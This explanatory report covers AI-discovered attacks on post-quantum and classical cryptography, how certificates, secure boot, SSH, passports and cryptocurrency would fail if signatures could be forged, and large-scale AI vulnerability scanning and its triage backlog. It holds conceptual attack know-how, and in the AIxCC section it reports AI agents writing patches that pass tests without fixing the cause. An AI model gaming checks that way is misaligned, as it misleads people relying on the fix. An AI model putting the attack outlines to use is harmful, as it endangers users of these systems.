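The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed. ML-KEM's three versions all use n = 256 and raise the rank k from 2 to 3 to 4. Log n therefore stays constant while the new attack's exponent grows with poly(k), so each increase in rank makes both the new attack and the old ones require much more computation. FN-DSA, a forthcoming signature standard, has less of this protection because its stronger version doubles n from 512 to 1024. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) includes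 FN-DSA among the schemes whose security analysis the new work could affect, though the attack breaks none of them.

Fixing n limits how the attack scales, but it would not help against a version that needed much less computation at n = 256. The Cryptography Incident Review Group used AI models to optimise the current attack and estimate the computation it needs, using assumptions that favoured the attacker. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group called this scale "galactic", after the computer science term for an algorithm that is faster only on inputs too large ever to occur. A cryptographer at MIT said that the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). A tiny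 part of such a machine could break RSA and elliptic curves.

Against the smallest version of ML-KEM, the attack would take roughly 256^(8c), or 2^(64c), operations, where c stands for everything the formula hides. The group's estimate implies that c is well above 15. NIST designed this version to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which it estimates would take roughly 2^143 elementary operations. For the attack to match that figure, c would have to fall to a little over 2. That is a huge reduction, though researchers often improve such constants.

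Experts agree that the work does not threaten encryption today, but differ in how much they expect that to change. Anthropic tried to extend the method into a practical threat and could not, according to its announcement, which Zvi reprints. The company still regards ML-KEM and ML-DSA as two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, though it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. The review group thinks it reasonable to expect a better attack in the near future, but leaves open whether the improvement will matter at real key sizes. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reports that MIT's Yael Tauman Kalai thinks the work won't threaten today's encryption. Her view and the review group's are compatible. Anthropic's failure to improve the attack is fairly weak evidence that it can't be improved, since the company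 tried for a short time and its models had given up too early on AES.

### Better news for unstructured lattices

Unstructured LWE has theoretical support that factoring lacks. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that anyone who can solve it for random keys can also use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. This addresses the concern that a problem might be hard in general but easy for typical keys, though nobody has proved that the hardest cases are hard.

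The review group says other findings in Anthropic's release strengthen the theoretical foundation for this kind of cryptography. Anthropic says the three remaining papers raise its confidence in unstructured lattices. It also looked for better attacks and found none, quantum or classical, on unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. The group considers these failed searches meaningful evidence, but how meaningful depends on how thoroughly the models searched. The group therefore asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they could not break and how much effort they put into each.

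Unstructured lattices require larger keys. The public key of FrodoKEM, the best-known scheme of this type, is 9,616 bytes at the lowest security level, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM.

### Attacks from the failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A separate set of attacks on structured lattices needs no quantum computer. It comes from work on 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT instance has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each of which can be met in any of three ways. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that, for any algorithm, the exponent would grow in proportion to n.

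In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that disproves the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). According to *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows like n × log log n / √(log n), a little more slowly than n. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the statement OpenAI had checked by computer correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to disprove ETH. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports that a preprint by Claude also claims to refute the hypothesis.

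To use this against a lattice, an attacker turns each bit of the secret into a true-or-false variable and the arithmetic into a network of small conditions. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT write out such an attack. It starts with binary secrets and a modulus that is a power of two. Because the errors are small, the attacker can discard most of each equation. If an error can take only four values, for instance, the attacker needs to keep only the remainders on division by 16.

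The ring structure keeps the network small because the repeating pattern in a structured block lets the attacker describe multiplication by that block with a number of links proportional to n. Size matters because the algorithm saves only a factor of about √(log n) in the exponent, and a translation that needed n log n variables would outweigh that saving. Under further assumptions, the paper extends the method to other secrets, moduli and rings, and to unstructured LWE.

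None of this helps an attacker in practice. Using the parameters OpenAI chose, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266). Smart's paper accordingly finds no key size at which the attack would beat ordinary attacks.

The same research also extends to elliptic curves. Smart's paper takes its central theorem from OpenAI's result and a preprint on elliptic-curve discrete logarithms. On 24 November a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms appeared on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post new papers. The Japanese engineer Satoru Kanno responded with *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, an article whose title asks whether ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature scheme, has really been broken. The algorithm probably uses the same theorem,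 in which case it would be faster than the square-root method only for impractically long keys.

Subexponential algorithms are often less alarming than the term suggests. Researchers have had them for LWE with small errors since at least 2011. In September 2026, Hu's *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* gave one for unstructured lattices, with an exponent proportional to n / ln ln n, where n is the number of unknowns. When n is 512, ln ln n is only about 1.8. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) extended this work to scaled-up versions of all seven lattice schemes in the third round of NIST's main competition. Both papers prove results about how security grows with problem size, which provide little information about any particular key.

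### RSA keys and the origin of the standard curves

The results on older cryptography are less surprising mathematically but closer to systems people have used. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other reduces the computation needed to factor such keys in bulk. NIST stopped allowing federal agencies to sign with keys of this size after 2013, but some old devices still depend on them.

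In September, Weis and Claude factored RSA-896 using the number field sieve, an existing algorithm. This was an engineering achievement and gives no new reason to think that factoring is easy. It shows that an AI model can help one person do a job that used to take a team of specialists.

In October an internal Claude model found evidence against an old suspicion that the National Security Agency had put a backdoor in the US standard elliptic curves. The curves contain constants made by running "seed" numbers through a hash function, and the agency supplied the seeds without explaining them. If it had known of a secret weakness affecting, say, one curve in a billion, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Anthropic reported that the model took less than half an hour to work out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock.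 The engineer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. The finding makes a deliberate backdoor much less likely, but it doesn't change how secure the curves are.

### How the findings compare

| Finding | What was new | Human part | Time and cost | Effect on keys in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | A hidden symmetry | Occasional non-technical guidance | 60 hours, about $100,000 | None, since HAWK was only a candidate |
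| 7-round AES | A fingerprint that removes one guess | A few prompts, then weeks of checking | About a week, about $100,000 | None |
| Module lattices | A quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm | Outside cryptographers assessed drafts | – | None at present |
| ETH-based lattice attacks | A compact translation into true-or-false conditions | Smart prompted ChatGPT | – | None |
| 1024-bit RSA | Two cheaper attacks | Experts guided the agents | Weeks | Old 1024-bit keys are weaker |
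| RSA-896 | Better use of a known method | One researcher worked with Claude | Ten days, about 30 processor-years | None directly |
| Curve seeds | The origin of the constants | – | Under half an hour | None |

So far, the most original mathematical results have been the furthest from affecting keys in use. The module-lattice algorithm and the refutation of ETH are major theoretical advances, but they apply only at sizes too large to occur in practice. The one finding that weakens deployed keys concerns a key size that was already obsolete. This may be a coincidence of the first few months, or it may be because experts have spent decades looking for attacks on the sizes people use and much less time on theoretical questions, which leaves more theory for a newcomer to discover.

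None of the published findings is a superhuman break, meaning a practical attack on current keys that human experts could not have found for many years, if ever. The HAWK attack began from a question that van Gent and Pulles had already posed, and the AES attack improved on a long series of human papers. People also chose most of the targets. *Exponential quantum speedup for F₃ⁿ-Subset-Sum?* (2026) describes a more even division of labour between researchers and AI on a variant of LWE with binary errors. The researchers had worked on the problem since the summer of 2025, and GPT-5.6 then supplied three key ingredients missing from their attempts. Later searches with GPT-6 improved a constant but did not find the stronger algorithm they wanted.

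The reasons to expect more discoveries are the speed of AI progress and the low price of an attempt. Anthropic says that in one year language models went from being unable to attack the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. At $100,000 an attempt, a company or government could afford to make the same attempt on every cipher in common use. Less-studied ciphers are probably the most exposed. Mythos broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer, using fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs.

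The published findings are also a biased sample, because a company can safely release an attack on a candidate scheme or on impractically long keys but has good reason to withhold one that works in practice. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding concern cryptography now in use, so the harmlessness of the published results is poor evidence that the withheld ones are harmless.

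## What would fail if public-key cryptography broke

If someone published a program that could compute any RSA or elliptic-curve private key from its public key in minutes on a laptop, attackers could read private traffic and forge digital signatures. The forgeries would do more harm, because the repairs depend on signatures. No AI company has publicly announced a way to compute private keys like this, as Tangermann notes in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026), although the article's headline suggests otherwise.

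### Live and recorded traffic

An eavesdropper needs both the codebreaking program and a copy of the traffic to read a session. The owner of a café's Wi-Fi, an internet provider or a government that taps cables can get that copy, but an amateur in another country usually can't.

Much web traffic would stay private from these eavesdroppers. By December 2026, 73% of human connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key agreement, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). These connections normally combine an elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM, so breaking the elliptic curve alone would not expose the traffic. The figure covers only the link between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often makes a separate connection to the website's own server, and that connection may still use an older method.

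Signal added post-quantum protection in 2023 and Apple's iMessage in 2024, but a messaging app that relies only on elliptic curves would no longer keep messages private. A VPN, which carries internet traffic through an encrypted tunnel, would also fail if it set up the tunnel using only Diffie–Hellman or elliptic curves. Encrypted email is even more exposed, because people often keep one key for years, and an attacker who recovered it could read every stored message encrypted with it.

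Forward secrecy, a feature of modern protocols, would not protect recorded sessions from an attacker who can break the key exchange. With forward secrecy, the two sides make new secret numbers for each session and delete them afterwards, so a thief who later steals the server's long-term private key will not find the old session secrets. But the recorded exchange contains enough information to calculate them. In the toy Diffie–Hellman exchange from the background section, suppose both parties have deleted their secret powers, 7 and 3. The new program can still recover the 7 from the recorded 17, and the eavesdropper can then compute the shared secret, 14.

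Forward secrecy still increases the number of keys an attacker must break. In older versions of TLS, the browser could encrypt a secret with the server's RSA key, so an attacker who broke that key could decrypt every session recorded while it was in use. With forward secrecy, the attacker must break a separate key for each session. This matters a great deal if each break costs a million dollars, but hardly at all if it costs a penny.

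Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Most recorded traffic loses its value quickly, but a diplomatic cable, a medical history or the name of a journalist's source may stay sensitive for decades. Sessions that used post-quantum key exchange and were recorded before the break would stay unreadable even though the websites proved their identity with older signatures, because nobody can impersonate a server in a session that has ended.

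### Forged certificates and DigiNotar

Cloudflare (2026) considers leaked data severe but broken authentication catastrophic. An attacker who can forge signatures can get between a customer and a bank, present a forged certificate and collect the password. Post-quantum key agreement doesn't prevent this, because the browser would agree on a strong key with the attacker instead of the bank.

The attacker could break a certificate authority's key instead of the bank's. Any authority on a browser's list can sign a certificate for almost any website, and the authorities' public keys come with the browser, so the attacker already has everything needed to run the program.

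In 2011 an intruder gained much the same power by breaking into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority. The security company Fox-IT investigated and reconstructed the intrusion in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). The intruder entered the outer network on 17 June, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion.

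It had missed a certificate for Google. From early August, someone used that certificate to redirect people in Iran to fake Google sites, probably by feeding false addresses to the servers that tell computers where to find a website. Investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, though several people may share one address and one person may use several. The attack ended on 29 August, after an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser posted about a warning it had displayed.

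The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates. The interim report, Prins's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (2011), lists 25 for the CIA's website and several for Microsoft's update service. It also explains how the attacker could have used one account to get into others. With a copy of the cookie that keeps a user logged in to Gmail, the attacker could have read the victim's stored messages, then asked Facebook or Twitter to send a password reset to that Gmail address.

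The clean-up was difficult because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and altered their logs. A certificate the intruder issued could also match a genuine one in everything but its key. So nobody could trust any DigiNotar certificate, including those the Dutch government used. The government asked for a delay in one Microsoft update so that organisations could replace their certificates first, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft patches SSL security threat*. Most phones and tablets remained vulnerable after the main desktop browsers rejected the certificates, SC Media reported. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

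DigiNotar's customers could buy new certificates from another authority. If RSA and elliptic curves both failed, nearly every authority would be in DigiNotar's position at once. Investigators would also have less evidence. Chrome and some other browsers now require certificates to appear in public logs, a safeguard that spread after DigiNotar, but a browser normally confirms this by checking the log's signature. An attacker who can forge signatures could forge that one too, without breaking into any server.

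Old signatures on documents would also lose their value as evidence. DigiNotar issued certificates for signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. If anyone could forge such a signature, a signed contract would prove little unless someone could show that it existed before the break, for example because a notary or archive kept a copy.

### Flame and the forged Microsoft signature

Flame was spyware that researchers discovered in May 2012, mainly on computers in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update. Its makers exploited a weakness in MD5, an old hash function that Microsoft was phasing out but had overlooked in a service that issued software licences.

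Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, explain how the attackers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint. One looked harmless, and they got Microsoft's licensing service to sign it. The other could be used to sign software in Microsoft's name. Because the fingerprints matched, Microsoft's signature on the first certificate was also valid for the second. An infected computer then caused others on the same local network to send their internet traffic through it. When one of them checked for a Windows update, the infected computer made it drop the encrypted connection and sent it Flame instead, with a signature that every version of Windows accepted.

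The security company Kaspersky estimated that Flame had infected 1,000 to 5,000 machines worldwide, according to VOA's *Fast Facts*. The attackers seem to have kept the number low by choosing their targets carefully, which probably helped Flame go unnoticed for at least two years. The forged signature would have worked on hundreds of millions of machines, so the low count is no limit on what a forged update could do.

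Microsoft quickly released an update that told Windows to reject the misused certificates. Its *Security Advisory 2718704* (2012) explains that it would add further protection for Windows Update only after most customers had the first fix. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Emergency Bulletin*, written as the fix came out, noted that Microsoft's bulletin did not address whether attackers could use the bad certificates to fake the patch. Microsoft replied the next day that an attacker would also need to intercept the victim's connection. The repair worked because Microsoft had other signatures that nobody could forge. If RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, it might have no such signatures that existing computers would accept.

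### Why a phone cannot safely download the repair

A phone's chip contains the phone maker's public key. When the phone starts, the chip uses this key to check the signature on the first program, which checks the next one, and so on until the phone is running. This is called secure boot. The phone also checks the maker's signature before it installs an update.

After the break, an attacker can take the public key from any phone of that model and compute the maker's private key. The maker writes an update that replaces the old signature check with a post-quantum one, but phones already in use support only the old check, so the maker has to sign the update with the old key. The attacker can sign a malicious update with the same key, and the phone can't tell which is genuine. Downloading the update over an encrypted connection doesn't help if the phone identifies the maker's server by a signature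 that the attacker can also forge.

The outcome depends on which update reaches the phone first. The genuine update makes the phone stop accepting updates signed with the old key. But if the attacker's update arrives first, the malicious software can block the genuine update and display a message saying it was installed, so the owner could not tell from the screen that the repair had failed.

The phone maker has a large advantage, because it can reach hundreds of millions of phones directly while an attacker must first intercept each phone's connection. Most phones on uncompromised networks would probably get the real update. The phones most at risk would be those on networks controlled by a hostile government or criminal, and those that are switched off or no longer receive updates. An update also can't replace a start-up key stored in the chip's permanent memory, so someone who gets hold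 of a phone with such a key could still load malicious software that the chip accepts.

A maker can avoid the race by putting a second, post-quantum key in the phone before the break. Otherwise, a shop could install the repair by cable from a computer that staff have good reason to trust, but this is slow and impractical for devices that are hard to reach, such as a sensor at the bottom of a well.

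### Logins, passports, cards and cryptocurrency

System administrators often log in to servers remotely with a protocol called SSH. The server holds the administrator's public key and admits anyone who can sign with the matching private key. Many of those public keys are easy to find. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, publishes its users' SSH public keys. An attacker could compute the matching private keys and try them on any server their owners might use, without intercepting anything.

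A modern passport has a chip with the holder's details and photograph, digitally signed by the issuing country. An attacker who recovered the country's signing key could make a chip with any name and face, and an automatic gate would accept it as genuine. Border officers could still examine the booklet and look up its number in a database. But passports commonly last ten years, and governments can't update the chips remotely.

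Payment cards would be less affected. When a shop's terminal is online, the card uses a symmetric key it shares with the issuing bank to compute a code for the purchase, which the bank checks. Public-key signatures matter mainly when a terminal accepts a card without contacting the bank, as some do on planes and at station gates. Banks could refuse offline payments, though this would cause some queues.

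Cryptocurrency owners have no bank to refuse or reverse a payment. In Bitcoin, whoever can make a valid elliptic-curve signature for a coin can spend it. Some old coins, including well over a million mined in Bitcoin's first years, have public keys visible in the transaction record, so a thief who could compute private keys from public ones could take them at once. Many newer addresses show only a hash of the public key until the owner spends from them. The payment reveals the key, and the network takes about ten minutes on average to confirm it. In that time a thief could compute the private key and send a rival payment with a higher fee.

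### What would keep working

The program in this scenario would not weaken AES or a sound hash function, so systems whose users already share a secret would mostly keep working.

| System | Why it survives | Where it is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted disks and backups | Symmetric keys protect the data | A forged update could copy files after the owner unlocks them |
| SIM authentication | The SIM card and the operator share a secret key | 5G hides the subscriber's identity with elliptic curves, so tracking people would be easier |
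| Kerberos, a common login system for office networks | It uses symmetric keys, often derived from passwords | Some smart-card logins use RSA or elliptic curves |
| Online card payments | The card and the bank share a key | Offline payments and fake shopping websites |
| Authenticator-app codes | The app and the website share a secret from set-up | A fake website could pass the code to the real one |
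| VPNs with a key installed in advance | That key also protects the tunnel | Somebody has to deliver the key safely |
| File fingerprints | Nobody can make a different file with the same fingerprint | The fingerprint has to come from a trusted source |

People could use these systems to organise the repair. Mobile phones would still connect, so a bank could call its customers and an engineer could read out the fingerprint of a patch to a colleague who recognises their voice. Office staff could still log in and replace keys on the machines they control. Shops could take cards while banks rebuilt their websites. The damage would be greatest where strangers need to trust each other.

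The surviving systems would still be vulnerable, because the computers they run on use public-key signatures to verify software updates. An attacker who installed a forged update on a Kerberos server could take every key it holds without breaking Kerberos itself. Many organisations might therefore turn off automatic updates as their first emergency measure, which would leave them exposed to ordinary software flaws.

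### A million dollars or a penny per key

The cost of a break determines who can use it and on what. If breaking each key cost $5 million, a government willing to spend $1 billion could break 200 keys. Using that budget on individual web sessions would be foolish, since forward secrecy gives each session a new key. Cloudflare expects attackers with a scarce and expensive method to concentrate on valuable keys that stay in use for a long time. The key of a certification authority or a phone maker would be such a target, because an attacker who breaks it once can use it against everyone who trusts it, which can make the cost per victim very low.

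Flame is a rough example of an expensive attack. It exploited MD5 to forge a certificate, as a public demonstration had done in 2008. *NSA and cryptanalysis*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, puts the cost of the 2008 demonstration at about $20,000 in rented computing. Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says* reports that the security researcher Alexander Sotirov thought Flame's forgery cost 10 to 100 times as much as that kind of attack. That would mean $200,000 to $2 million. Marc Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 attack, agreed that Flame's would have cost significantly more but thought too little was known about the method to price the computing. Fillinger and Stevens later estimated that each attempt took about 40,000 processor-core hours, and the attackers probably needed many attempts to get the timing right. A large criminal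 group could afford that much computing, although designing the attack also took expertise in cryptography.

At one cent per key, $1 million would be enough to decrypt 100 million recorded sessions. Intelligence agencies could decrypt their archives in bulk, and criminals could forge small businesses' certificates or steal from cryptocurrency wallets that hold only a few dollars. An abusive partner who controls the home router could read any household traffic the break had left unprotected. Many of these attackers would have no reason to keep quiet about what they had done, so the attacks would probably be much more visible than the Flame malware.

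How hard a key is to break may also depend on its length. Matishak and Martin report that in December 2026 the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move to post-quantum methods. This would help against an attack that becomes much harder as keys grow, but not against the program imagined here, which breaks long keys almost as easily as short ones.

### What the damage might cost

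Published economic estimates mostly concern a narrower event than a public break. *Prosperity at Risk* (2023), from the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, considers an attacker who uses a quantum computer to cut one of the five largest American banks off from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. It estimates the indirect loss to the economy at roughly $2 trillion to $3.3 trillion. Most of that loss comes from the assumption that one bank's trouble spreads to others and causes a recession. The estimate also assumes that the attack succeeds, but forging signatures may not be enough to stop a bank's payments. The central bank could also respond by lending money or extending the working day.

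In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee used real payment data to model how disruption would spread on a day when one large bank can receive money but not send it. If the bank is one of the five most active, the disruption affects 38% of the network on average. The study estimates the effects of a given disruption, but not how likely a cryptographic attack is to cause one.

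In 2017 attackers took over the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program and used it to spread destructive software called NotPetya. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The attackers broke into the software company without breaking any cryptography, but victims' computers received the malicious update much as they would if attackers could forge signatures. NotPetya began with one program used mainly in one country, so a forged update for a major operating system could do far more damage. Multiplying the $10 billion by the number of vulnerable programs would still give a poor estimate, because the same computers would be counted many times and companies would start disconnecting them after the first attacks.

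## Finding software vulnerabilities in bulk with AI

An attacker can forge certificates without any new mathematics if the software that checks them has a flaw. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found such a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that an attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. wolfSSL's developers have since patched it. Such flaws are difficult to deal with because there are so many. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had a list of 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and knew of patches for 629.

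### How an AI system finds a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's procedure for finding vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. Claude ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. The researchers then start many copies of Claude, each on a different file, with a short instruction to find a security vulnerability.

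Each copy of the model reads the code, guesses what might go wrong and runs the program to test the guess. For example, the model found a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that human reviewers and automated tests had missed for 16 years. FFmpeg splits each frame into numbered slices and records which slice each block of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean that no slice owns the block, but a frame could also have a slice with that number. The decoder would then treat a block that doesn't exist as real and write data outside the memory it should use. Ordinary videos don't trigger the flaw because they have only a handful of slices per frame.

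Memory errors like this are easy to confirm because a checking tool can stop the program when it accesses the wrong memory. The researchers sent Mozilla 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser, and all were real. The checking tool doesn't detect mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login check that admits the wrong person.

The last step is to judge what an attacker could do with the flaw. Many flaws only crash the program. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Another copy of the model reads each report and filters out trivial problems. Human experts then check the most serious reports. They gave 89% of the first 198 exactly the same severity rating as Claude did.

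Searching for vulnerabilities with AI is cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found dozens of flaws, including one that was 27 years old.

### A contest with planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so we can't tell how many a scan has missed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in copies of real programs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

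Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Any one system probably missed more. The average cost was about $152 per task. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. It found 34 of the 63. The contestants found 22 that it missed, often because triggering them required input in a complicated format that a language model could work out from the code.

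The AI-written patches were less reliable. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two simple AI agents. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. For instance, when a program could get stuck in an endless loop, an agent might limit the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Both agents used a model from February 2025, and newer models probably do better. The finalists' accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%, and the winner's was 84%.

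The systems also found real flaws. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced all 27 candidates, but that some didn't count as security problems or no longer needed fixing. Between the end of the contest and March 2026, the finalists found another 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Scans of real software

Google's Big Sleep agent had found its first real flaw by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. The flaw was in SQLite, a widely used database engine. In July 2025 Google Cloud announced that the agent had helped find another SQLite flaw, one known only to attackers, who were about to use it. If so, finding it was more useful than finding hundreds of flaws that no attacker would ever discover. But Google would not explain how it foiled the attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical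 Vulnerability*, so outsiders can't judge how close it was.

Anthropic's scans are much larger. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to about 50 partner organisations. Within about a month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws from this scan and judged 94.2% to be real.

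That rate overstates how useful the list is. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. The firms also started with the findings that looked most serious, so the other 31,590 may be less accurate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Of five findings in curl, a program for transferring data, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Garrity works for a company that sells help with ranking vulnerabilities, but the ratings come from Anthropic's records.

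The security writer Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he finds it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it. Anthropic does publish a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the details, but they can't tell from the hashes whether the unpublished findings matter.

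### Where the backlog forms

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the number of reports and patches in May. Comparing these counts with those from November gives a rough speed for each stage.

| Stage | By 22 May 2026 | By 2 November 2026 | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | about 640 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 150 |
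| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 | about 23 |

The rates are approximate, partly because Anthropic removed duplicates in between, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

If these rates held for a year, starting with no backlog, 25,480 suspected flaws would be waiting for someone to check and report them, 6,604 would be waiting for a patch, and 1,196 would have one. If we also assume that every four weeks, half the machines still missing a patch install it, a computer that ran all the affected software would be missing about 130 of those patches at any time.

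Most of the backlog is waiting for triage (the checking and sorting of findings), but faster triage alone would not produce more patches. If Anthropic doubled its rate of reporting, maintainers would receive reports of another 7,800 flaws during the year, but the number of patches would stay at 1,196. Doubling the rate of repair would double that number. Some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

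Maintainers can fix more than 23 flaws a week, because that figure leaves out flaws reported by other people and repairs made without telling Anthropic, and because some of the reports are recent. But even if they fixed three times as many, reports would arrive more than twice as fast as fixes.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing each report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026 after a flood of AI-written nonsense. Reports have since become much better, but good ones take longer to assess and rarely include a fix. Stenberg also quotes a security company's example of an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

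AI can speed up repair too. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, said in November that developers were fixing flaws in one part of the kernel faster than new reports came in, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). He thought most other parts had not reached that point. Companies can move faster still when they own the code, which is largely why users of an Anthropic scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The security company Trail of Bits and OpenAI have tried lending open-source maintainers both engineers and models. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects.

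### From patch to attack

Attackers can also use a public patch to find the flaw it fixes, and they have become faster at exploiting such flaws. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. At the installation rate assumed above, only about 12% of machines would have the patch after five days.

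AI probably shortens this time further. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws in 2026 mainly to attackers rapidly turning known flaws into exploits, and less to new zero-days. In open-source projects, clues to a flaw may appear before its official announcement. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from these clues, which makes it harder to keep a flaw secret while developers fix it.

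Installing every patch at once is also risky. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages in November at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and others, and suggests that hurried patching caused some of them.

Attackers use only a small share of flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the public catalogue gained 100,222 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Zero Day Clock warns that some of that growth may come from a change in who can add entries. The number of flaws known to have been used in attacks has also grown, but estimates of the increase differ. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. Google counted 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a pace about two-thirds higher. The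 security company VulnCheck found that the exploited share stayed near 1.4%, which would mean the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled.

Defenders would do best to repair the few dangerous flaws first, if they could identify them. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers were known to have exploited. Claude and the maintainers disagreed so much about severity that a model's rating is a poor way to choose which flaws to repair first.

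### Whether flaws are plentiful or scarce

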